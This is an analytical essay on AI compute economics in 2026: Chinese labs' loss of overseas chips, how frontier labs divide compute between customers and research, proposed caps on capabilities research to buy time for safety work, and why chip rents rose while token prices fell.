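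Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects this to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, The Business Times reported. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, a lab would have to lose about three quarters of its chips for its research to slow by half. So either Moonshot depends very heavily on overseas data centres, or losing compute slows research more than that formula suggests. Customers would also be using older models between releases. Even if each new Kimi model were as close to the frontier on release day as the last, a one-year interval would increase Moonshot's average lag by about three months.

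These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Chinese companies have some reason to stress the damage while the Commerce Department accepts comments on the rule until January 19. But The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes Chinese developers as under sudden pressure from the chip rule and the crackdown on distillation. The Business Times adds that data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. If they succeed, American competitors will get some of the chips that Chinese labs lose.

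Anthropic has described two possible versions of 2028. In one, America tightens export controls and stops distillation, and keeps its lead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up. The scenarios don't separate the two policies, which work in different ways and both became stricter in 2026. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, supporters of export controls will probably credit the chip rule, but better protection against distillation could just as easily be the cause. American labs are also speeding up their own research, which would widen the gap in points even without new policy.

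Comparing the Chinese labs with developers outside China could help separate these causes. Mistral, a French company, also has much less compute than the leaders and faces the same safeguards against distillation, but the new rule does not stop it from renting chips. If the Chinese labs' lag grows by several months and Mistral's does not, the loss of chips is the likely reason. If both fall behind by the same amount, export controls probably had little to do with it. The comparison would be limited because Mistral is only one company and may have done less distilling to begin with.

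If Chinese developers lost most of their overseas compute and still stayed about four months behind through several releases in 2027, that would be strong evidence against the view that export controls widen the gap. Anyone making that argument would have to show that the developers had really lost the chips, since smuggling or weak enforcement would produce the same lag. They would also have to count China's closed models, because the open-weight lag will grow if Chinese labs stop publishing their best work, even if Chinese AI has not slowed down.

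### If data runs short before chips

Data may also become the scarce input, in which case a lab with fewer chips might be at less of a disadvantage. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the publication Transformer, sets out the argument. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that AI research consists of many skills learned through experience, such as choosing experiments or running a huge computing cluster. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks it would take months to gather enough material, and the first attempt to train on it would fail.

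Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds practice environments for frontier labs. These are simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. He says a shortage of human experts limits how fast his company can make good environments. A lab cannot fix that shortage by renting more GPUs.

Compute can, however, produce data. A model can write a million mathematics problems, attempt each one many times and keep the solutions that pass a check. Some people guess that labs already use around 20 percent of their compute to generate data. Forethought's Tom Davidson argues that people learn from far less data than AI does (a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours). He concludes that much more efficient learning must be possible, and that automated researchers might find out how.

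Both sides are probably right about different kinds of work. When a computer can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics and the parts of AI research with a clear score, labs can use compute to generate data fairly easily, so the lab with the most compute keeps its advantage. When only an expert can judge the result, or the result takes years to arrive, getting data depends more on money and on having customers who bring real problems. A data shortage would therefore help a company with many users and few chips, but it would not obviously help Moonshot or Mistral, because the frontier labs spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

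Scarce data would also make distillation more valuable. A follower that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of the experts Anthropic paid and the practice environments it built. In September, Anthropic accused other labs of sending it their users' data. If the accusation is true, those labs were combining real questions from their own customers with a rival's answers.

### Catching up and overtaking

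Distillation and copied methods can bring a developer close to the leader but not past it, because they provide only what the leader has already achieved. To overtake the leader, a lab needs something the leader lacks. Ho thinks only original research can provide that, among the routes he examined. Original research is also where extra compute helps most. Ho considers it possible but unlikely that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would make a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

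A developer a few months behind the leader can still be in a good position. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. A follower whose models can do such work can take sales from the leader, and can move ahead if the leader stops for a safety problem or makes a bad bet on its next model.

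Automated research would in some ways make it harder for developers with less compute to keep up, because the labs with the most chips could run the most agents. If a leader's agents improved its internal model every few weeks, competitors could soon learn little about its best model from the one it sold. Departing staff might also have fewer secrets to take with them if agents had made most of the discoveries.

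But followers would have agents too. A model four months behind the best could still read every published paper, suggest how a rival had achieved a result, and test the suggestions continuously. The team that imitated AlphaFold 2 needed seven months, and good agents might do similar work in only a few weeks. The chips available for testing would limit these agents, so automation would probably help a follower with a third of the leader's compute much more than one with a thirtieth.

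How close Chinese labs can stay depends largely on timing. The AI Futures Project expects 2027 and 2028 to be the crucial period for automated research. Its *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, will still be behind in those years, making expensive chips that perform worse. Chinese developers would then face automated research just after losing much of their access to foreign data centres. Ho also doubts that the gap will narrow much within two or three years, but he is less sure about the longer run, when Chinese factories may be able to supply the chips that American rules now keep out.

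## How labs divide compute between customers and research

When Moonshot ran short of chips in July, it turned new subscribers away. Labs with far more compute also have to choose between serving customers and doing research, because the number of chips they can use in a given month is roughly fixed. Serving customers brings in revenue now, which pays for more chips later, while research leads to better models later. How a lab divides its chips is better evidence of its managers' beliefs than their statements to investors, because any division means giving something up.

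### The value of the last chip

A lab gets the most out of its chips when the last one it gives to customers is worth as much as the last one it gives to research. If a chip would be worth more in research, the lab should move it there, and keep moving chips until the difference disappears. This works because returns diminish on both sides. The first chips go to the customers who pay the most and the most promising research ideas, and later ones go to less valuable work.

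Suppose the value of each use rises with the square root of the compute it gets:

total value = a√(customer share) + b√(research share)

The last chip is worth the same in both uses when the ratio of research compute to customer compute is (b/a)², where a reflects the value of customer compute and b the value of research compute. If a and b are equal, the lab splits its chips evenly. Suppose its managers then see a 25 percent chance that AI will soon take over research and make the leader's position permanent, and that research would be worth five times as much in that case. The expected value of b doubles (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2), so the ratio rises to four and research gets 80 percent of the chips. Managers can therefore have good reason to put most of their compute into research even if they think this scenario probably won't happen.

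If managers think the decisive stage is three years away, using compute to serve customers now may be the best preparation, because the revenue will buy chips in time. If it is six months away, most of that revenue will arrive too late.

A lab that devotes a large share of its compute to research doesn't necessarily expect a decisive stage of recursive self-improvement. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, found that models six months old or less bring in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. An ordinary software company would also spend heavily on research if its products aged that fast.

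### What the accounts show

Based on press reports, Epoch AI says OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The $1 billion was only part of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI puts the full research and development cost at about $5 billion, so inference made up roughly a quarter of compute spending.

According to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), only about $500 million of the $5 billion, or 9.6 percent, paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and other research. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public, and got 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. They had expected followers to spend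 relatively more on final runs, since followers can skip experiments that the leaders have already done, but only MiniMax's figure fits that expectation.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a single video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. All three figures are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

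The next table shows how five sets of accounts and estimates divide compute between research and customers:

| Lab and period | Research and development | Customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% | Estimate from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Estimate from reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | About 40% | Estimate from press reports |
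| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% | Company accounts |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | Company accounts |

Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2025 is an even split between customers and research. This is close to a projection, also reported by Epoch AI, that the company would spend about $9 billion on research compute that year, or 55 percent of its $16.3 billion cloud bill. Neither figure includes the chips Microsoft used for selling access to OpenAI's models. Counting them would raise the customer share to about 60 percent, based on Epoch AI's rough estimate of their number.

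Epoch AI calls its 2025 estimate for Anthropic somewhat speculative. It took a reported $4.1 billion for training models and estimated $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. Anthropic's share-sale filing has since provided firmer limits. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest covers research and model development, but also free users and the staff's own use of Claude.

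The Chinese figures are weak evidence of what anyone believes about the future, because a lab with few customers will spend nearly all its compute on research whatever it believes. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in the first half of 2025, and other companies can serve its models on their own chips because it publishes the parameters.

Nobody outside the labs knows how they divide compute within research. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns in judging whether AI progress will accelerate is how research spending is split between people, data, experiments and AI agents. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month. Six more months at that rate would multiply their use by 64, and agents would then compete with experiments, and perhaps with customers,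 for chips.

Safety research gets a small share of research compute. Gan cites Anthropic as saying that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. In 2024, a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use.

### What Anthropic gives up for research

Anthropic's accounts also roughly indicate how highly it values research. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. The return on the compute that served paying customers was much higher.

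EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year. It is less than the $9.7 billion Garfinkle reported for developing models alone, so the two figures must count different things. If paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the $8.945 billion, they used no more than about $2.4 billion of compute. They paid Anthropic $16.29 billion, or nearly seven dollars for each dollar of compute that served them.

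Anthropic says in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. If so, moving some chips from research to customers could have earned several times their cost within months. Anthropic left them in research, so by the rule above its managers must have thought the last dollar spent on research compute was worth several dollars too. The figure is probably below seven dollars, because the next customers might have paid less than existing ones and some chips may have been unsuitable for serving customers.

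Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a set of notes on an interview, quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, as saying that the company reserves a minimum of compute for developing models, which it "will not go below" even when customers need more. The notes interpret Anthropic's usage limits as a result of that policy. A fixed minimum is a cruder rule than comparing what the last chip adds in each use, but it can protect research from managers who see lost sales every day and wait months for the results of an experiment.

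### Closing Sora and holding back models

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its app for generating short videos. Video takes much more computation than text, so the app used a lot of chips for each user. OpenAI evidently thought those chips would be worth more in other uses, which could have been research or serving customers who paid better. Its other reasons were that it was concentrating on coding tools and business users after losing sales to Anthropic, and that Sora had drawn complaints about deepfakes and copyright. The closure is good evidence that OpenAI was short of compute, but weak evidence that it expected self-improvement to decide the race.

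Labs also keep some of their strongest models to themselves for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This saves the chips that would have served the model to the public, but a lab might also hold a model back because it fears hackers or distillation, or because the model is expensive to run. Azhar's finding suggests that waiting is expensive, since customers move quickly to the newest models. If a lab had finished its safety tests and had chips to spare, but still kept its best model internal for six months, it would give up a great deal of revenue, and automated research would be a likely reason.

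### A cap on capabilities research

If a lab would otherwise put most of its compute into improving its models, a government that wanted to slow AI down could restrict that share. On November 18, 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed doing this in two stages.

Companies would first publish how they use their compute. Each would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long, and convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI and human reviewers would then decide which jobs contributed to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, and an independent auditor would check the result. Companies would then move compute from capabilities research to other uses until the share spent on capabilities research fell below a cap. Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15 percent.

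They illustrate the idea with a sample disclosure. The numbers do not describe any real company, and the second column shows capabilities work at about 20 percent, a looser limit than the 15 percent cap:

| Use | Sample disclosure | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
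| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The columns fall slightly short of 100 percent because the sample treats customer traffic that the lab later trains on as capabilities work.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar result. Cutting capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent of compute would leave it with less than a quarter of its chips. But the leading labs have been roughly quadrupling their compute each year, and at that rate 15 percent of the larger total would match the original 64 percent after a little over a year. Research compute would then keep growing, about a year behind where it would have been without the cap.

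The cap can therefore buy time only once. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. In an earlier plan, *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project proposed adjusting the required allocations as models became more capable. It also considered limiting how capable a model a lab could use to automate its research. Such a limit could keep tightening as compute grew, but it would need reliable tests of unreleased models.

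### Who should give up chips for safety

The sample reallocation gives customers most of the compute it takes from capabilities research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks instead whether a lab that has to do more safety research should take the chips from customers or from capabilities research.

His model makes these assumptions:

- There is one lab, and a regulator can see how it uses its chips and enforce any split. A deadline takes the place of competitors, because nothing may arrive more than 12 months late.
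- The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers.
- Its compute doubles every six months, and the speed of its research rises with the square root of the compute it uses.
- At full speed, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of it. The danger ends after that.
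- Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over those 18 months.

The 75 percent figure comes from an AI Futures Project example and is not Gan's forecast. His answer about who should pay is the same at 25 percent.

Taking chips from customers reduces the services they receive but causes no delays. Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each more dangerous model arrives. However, people then live with each risky model for longer, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capabilities research ends.

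Gan compares the two sources by how much risk they remove for each unit of service that customers lose. Risk here means cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The figures are for moving a small share of compute into safety, scaled up to a full unit:

| | From customers | From research, if customers can use all the chips it later frees | From research, if customers can use none of them |
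|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | 3.29 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Services lost | 39.3 | 66.1 | 37.1 |
| Risk removed per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

In this example, taking chips from capabilities research is always about 25 percent more effective for safety than taking them from customers, but it can also lead to a larger loss because the research finishes later. If customers could use every chip that research frees at the end, the delay would deprive them of a lot of compute, so taking chips from them now does less harm. If they could use none of those chips, the lab should take chips from capabilities research instead. The two options are equally good when customers could use 63.5 percent of all compute at the end.

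The answer also depends on capabilities research's starting share of compute, because losing one point slows research only a little when that share is already large. Gan finds that above a starting share of 64 percent, research should give up the point even if customers could use all the freed chips. Anthropic's 73 percent would be above that threshold, unlike OpenAI's half. But the 73 percent includes compute for free users and internal work, so Anthropic's true share could also be below the threshold.

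The timing of a lab's safety research matters more than whether the compute for it comes from customers or from capabilities research. If customers give up a constant share, safety research gets 14.8 percent of compute throughout and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. A plan that starts with over a third of compute in safety research and then reduces that share lowers the chance to 51.0 percent for the same loss of services. Early safety work protects against everything that comes later, and there are fewer chips to take from customers early on. Letting the regulator cut capabilities research too lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point, but such cuts help considerably more if a larger loss of services is allowed.

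This result relies on Gan's questionable assumption that how much safety researchers learn depends on their share of compute, not the amount. Under this assumption, they learn as much in a month from 10 percent of a small data centre as from 10 percent of one four times the size. If the amount matters instead, the case for spending early is weaker. Gan also assumes that safety research is quite productive. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as that, slowing capabilities research would remove less risk than taking chips from customers, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

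Gan's formula can also test the proposed cap. If a lab cut capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent at the start of the 18 months, the period would last about nine months longer. The delay is less than a year because the lab keeps making progress while its compute catches up. The model also suggests that a regulator should use the first of those months for safety, when the sample reallocation would give safety and all other non-capabilities research only 11 percent.

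### Checking what the chips are for

Auditors can count chips fairly easily, but they have a harder time telling what the chips are doing. The United Nations (2025) notes in a brief on verification that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud companies can tell training from inference, but an experiment to make a model more honest can look much the same from outside as one to make it better at coding.

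Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. That makes it harder to get around the cap by calling ordinary research "safety", but it also puts much real safety research under the cap, where it would have to compete with work that makes money. They admit that the boundary is hard to define and that they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

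In Gan's model, a regulator does the most harm by being wrong about whether safety research also advances capabilities. If the regulator has to set one fixed rule without knowing this, the chance of catastrophe could be as much as 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary, assuming customers can use all the freed chips. Finding out how productive safety research is would not reduce this worst case.

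A lab could also make research compute look like customer use by moving the work to a contractor. For example, a contractor could buy access to Claude and use it to write practice problems for Anthropic's next model. Larsen and Dean would count customer traffic as research if the lab later trains on it, but to find it, an auditor would have to trace the data through another company.

Promises are even harder to judge without disclosure. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If the pledge covered only chips already in use, it amounted to at most about 1.2 percent of the company's compute by the end of 2025, so OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the share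 going to safety became negligible.

### How much a cap would hold back

Even a perfectly enforced cap might affect research less than its size suggests. If compute and research labour substitute easily for each other, a lab could use better agents to get more from its remaining experiments. But the agents' compute would count towards the cap, so the lab would need more efficient agents rather than simply more of them.

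The cap would reduce experiments much more than final training runs. If final runs take about a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, they would use about 6 percent of all compute in the sample lab, well under the 15 percent cap. The lab could still train a full-sized model but would have to give up most of its experiments. Followers need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, and developers in countries without a cap would lose nothing. Restrictions on compute are also politically contested, according to the United Nations brief, because some countries already use export controls on chips against others. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't accept most such limits unless the whole industry does.

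An industry-wide cap on the share of compute used for research would still affect the labs unequally. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had less total compute than OpenAI but used a larger share of it for research. By the 2025 shares in the first table, it had about 82 percent as much research compute as OpenAI. If both labs had been limited to using 15 percent of their compute for research, it would have had 68 percent as much. Under a cap, a lab could no longer make up for having fewer chips by using a larger share of them for research, so total compute would have a greater influence on which lab led.

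## How scarce compute changes prices and access

AI labs' customers mostly paid less in 2026, even though reserving chips for research leaves a lab with fewer to serve customers. Between March and December, the rent for one of Nvidia's newest chips nearly quadrupled, while OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly cut the prices of their models.

### From a chip's rent to a customer's bill

Labs charge developers by the token. The price depends on what the chip costs to rent, how many tokens it produces, and the lab's gross margin, which here means the share of the price left after paying for the compute:

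price per token = rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the number of tokens for Kimi K2.6, whose design is public. The chips running the model first process the customer's whole input in parallel, and their arithmetic speed limits how fast they can do this. They then generate the answer one token at a time. Memory speed matters more in this step because the chips have to fetch the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory for each new token.

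A provider spreads that cost by answering many customers at once. In theory, a rack of 72 GB200 chips becomes more efficient with each added customer until it is serving about 870 at once. After adjusting for real test results, Epoch AI estimates that a rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, the rate falls to about 30 percent of that, or about 6 million tokens an hour per chip.

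Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Input that the model has recently read costs only $0.20 per million, as ModelIndex.ai's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, each with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and that four fifths of the input is repeated. Leaving out the fee for storing that text, the bill is:

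- New input: 5 million tokens × $8 = $40
- Repeated input: 20 million tokens × $0.20 = $4
- Output: 1 million tokens × $40 = $40
- Total: $84

Palazzolo puts Anthropic's margin at about 85 percent in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That matches the nearly seven dollars of revenue Anthropic earned for each dollar of compute used to serve paying customers. At that margin, $12.60 of the $84 pays for compute. At $8.92 an hour, a recent market rate for Nvidia's B200, that buys 1.4 chip-hours. Each chip would then generate about 700,000 tokens an hour, roughly a ninth of the estimate for Kimi K2.6.

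That is plausible for a much larger model, but Anthropic doesn't publish its model's size or its cost per chip. The estimate of 6 million tokens an hour for Kimi is probably also too high for everyday service. At that rate, the same work would cost about $1.50 in compute, but Epoch AI's figures imply that Moonshot charged about $12 for it in May, and Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost. Idle or older chips could explain part of the difference.

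How much customers notice a change in rents depends on the seller's margin. If rents rose by half, the compute in the example would cost $18.90. Anthropic could keep the same profit in dollars by raising its price 7.5 percent, or leave the price alone and accept a margin of 77.5 percent. A company selling at cost would have to charge 50 percent more.

### Chip rents in 2026

The rent for an H100 fell from around $8 an hour in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, then rose to $2.64 by April 2026, according to the consulting firm BCG. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed the spring increase to demand for Claude, the popularity of open-weight models, and newly funded labs looking for chips.

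Rental prices for newer chips rose much more. A B200 cost $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 about six weeks later, according to an index kept by the data company Ornn. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives Ornn's later figures as $6.38 in early September and $8.92 in early December. SemiAnalysis's figures for the same three months show a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. Much of the market is private contracts, so no index covers all of it.

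Prices may have risen partly because renters noticed that the new chips were a bargain. A B200 does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, so its rent per H100-equivalent was about 90 cents an hour in March. By December it was about $3.60. In October, the typical advertised rent for an actual H100 was $3.53, though transactions averaged $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that advertised prices also rose more for newer chips. Over about two years, the median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024, but only from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023.

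The largest renters have often paid more than the market rate because they need huge numbers of connected chips and strong security. SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). That is about $6.10 an hour per H100-equivalent, more than twice the ordinary rent for an H100 in April. Constantin also cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres. The chips may therefore have been worth less to SpaceX than to Anthropic, so the deal is weaker evidence that Elon Musk doubts the value of compute.

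Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a contract that runs to June 2029, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). The contract covers 110,000 GPUs, so the price is about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to reach $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in their agreements.

In late November the market showed signs of cooling. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut the hourly rent it charges for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. Rents for the B300, a newer chip than the B200, had fallen 24 percent since mid-October.

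The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Days later, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some start-ups might have rented more servers than they could use.

But this was a modest fall from a very high level, and the B200 still cost about 40 percent more in December than three months earlier. According to Сизов, Ornn's head of markets told reporters that the rule against renting chips to Chinese companies had caused a single dip, and Silicon Data, another index provider, saw no effect on demand. One cloud company's chief executive estimated that the rule would return perhaps a gigawatt of capacity to the market. A gigawatt is a lot for a small developer, but only about a fifth of what analysts expected Anthropic alone to have by the end of the year.

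The two sides of the largest contract disagree about whether the rentals will continue. In November, Anthropic executives told analysts that the company would not rent from SpaceX past the middle of 2027, according to 凤凰网. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more. Each side has an interest in its own account, since Anthropic may be negotiating a lower rent and SpaceX got nearly a third of its third-quarter revenue from Anthropic.

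### Limits, meters and withheld models

When customers pay a flat subscription, a chip shortage leads to usage limits or outages rather than higher prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes both happening to Anthropic's paying customers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic capped use during peak hours, and OpenAI responded that it would double its own limits. A source told Axios that Anthropic scheduled training around the peaks, so customers and researchers to some extent took turns using its compute.

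AI companies also began charging heavy users for what they used. BCG gives this sequence:

- **March:** Windsurf, a coding tool, replaced its flat credits with weekly limits.
- **Early April:** OpenAI began charging for its coding agent, Codex, by the token instead of by the message.
- **Days later:** GitHub tightened the limits on its coding assistant, Copilot.
- **April:** Anthropic began moving business customers to a fee of $20 per user plus the normal price for every token.

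BCG says Anthropic explicitly linked its pricing change to the shortage of compute. Charging by the token makes better use of scarce chips than a usage cap does, because customers give up their least valuable work first. But labs would have had a reason to charge by the token even with plenty of chips, because a flat fee makes light users pay for heavy ones. An agent working all afternoon can use hundreds of times as many tokens as someone asking a few questions.

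BCG expects prices to change with demand, as wholesale electricity prices do. Franzen reports that Anthropic already charges twice as much for a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. Faster service takes more compute per token, because a rack that serves fewer customers at once can answer each one faster but writes fewer tokens in total.

Withholding a model, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos model in the spring, is the strictest form of rationing if the reason is a shortage of chips. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, is meant for computer security work and costs the same as Fable 5.2. It would probably cost more if it still took an unusual amount of compute to run. The equal price suggests that any remaining limits on access have more to do with the danger of misuse, though it is little evidence of why Anthropic withheld the first model.

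### Why list prices fell while rents rose

Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, collected the price changes up to late September. With Anthropic's November cut added, the prices per million tokens of new input, repeated input and output are:

| Model line | Summer 2026 | Latest listed here |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $0.50 / $30 (June) | $2 / $0.10 / $10 (September) |
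| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $0.10 / $6 (June) | $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 (September) |
| Claude Opus | $5 / $0.50 / $25 (July) | $4 / $0.20 / $20 (September) |
| Claude Fable | $10 / $1 / $50 (June) | $8 / $0.20 / $40 (November) |

Agent work that costs $84 with Fable 5.2 would have cost $120 with Fable 5 in June. The price of long sessions fell even more, because an agent has already read most of the text it processes.

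Competition explains much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models on the same day in September. Woolf notes that OpenAI's 80 percent cut to Luna's price in July moved the model ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 was 20 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at launch, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

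Better engineering also helped. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less compute to run than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. A lab that gets twice as many tokens from a chip can pay double the rent for that chip without charging customers more.

Parekh puts the rise in B200 rents since late August at 48 percent and the fall in Anthropic's token prices at 49 percent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes from rising rents and falling token prices that AI companies' costs are "underwater" compared with what they can charge, but these trends alone do not show this. If Anthropic had started with an 85 percent margin, paid the full rent increase on every chip and gained nothing from better engineering, its margin on customer requests would still have been about 56 percent.

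Research is a separate cost, and expensive chips reduce the money available for it. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 times its total spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter to 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. So far, the labs have absorbed much of the cost of scarce chips instead of passing it on to customers.

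### The argument that compute will become much more expensive

Dwarkesh Patel argues that these changes could be just starting. He says Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while a typical lab's compute grows about threefold. If both trends continue, each unit of compute has to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue each year as it did the year before. Labs can do this by raising their margins, using a larger share of their chips to serve customers, or paying more for compute and passing on the cost.

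Patel thinks the first two will soon run out. A lab with an 80 percent margin that relied on margins alone would need a 94 percent margin after a year. Serving more customers would take chips from the research that keeps its models competitive. He therefore expects compute to become more expensive, and thinks an H100-equivalent able to do a software engineer's job might rent for over $250,000 a year. That is about $28.50 an hour, roughly ten times what an H100 cost in October's transactions.

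Higher rents would normally lead manufacturers to make more chips, but Patel doubts that they can do so quickly. He breaks down the growth in supply as follows:

| Source of growth | Yearly increase |
|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.4 times |
| New factories | 1.2 times |
| Production capacity taken from phones and other devices | 1.8 times |
| Together | About 3 times |

A shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits limits new chip factories until at least 2030. Manufacturers can also increase the supply of AI compute by shifting production from other chips to AI chips, but they will soon have little left to shift. Patel expects AI to take 86 percent of the output of one leading manufacturing process by the end of 2027, up from 60 percent. Without further shifts, supply would grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

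Expensive compute would also favour the most efficient model. Suppose it can do a task in one chip-hour and a rival's model needs two. When a chip costs $3 an hour, the better model saves $3 of compute, so its owner can charge up to $3 more per task. At $20 an hour, the owner can charge up to $20 more. The leading lab could then outbid everyone else for chips, while a newcomer without revenue could hardly afford any. If Patel is right, scarcity could protect a leader even without self-improving AI, although the leader would need the most efficient model as well as the most chips.

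### How close demand is to capacity

Epoch AI's estimates support the idea of a coming shortage, but they are very uncertain. At the end of 2025, the world's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 percent of all AI compute, could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running a model like Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for requests with 128,000 input tokens, and the high figure is for requests with 8,000. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

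Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, their demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, though much of that may come from small models.

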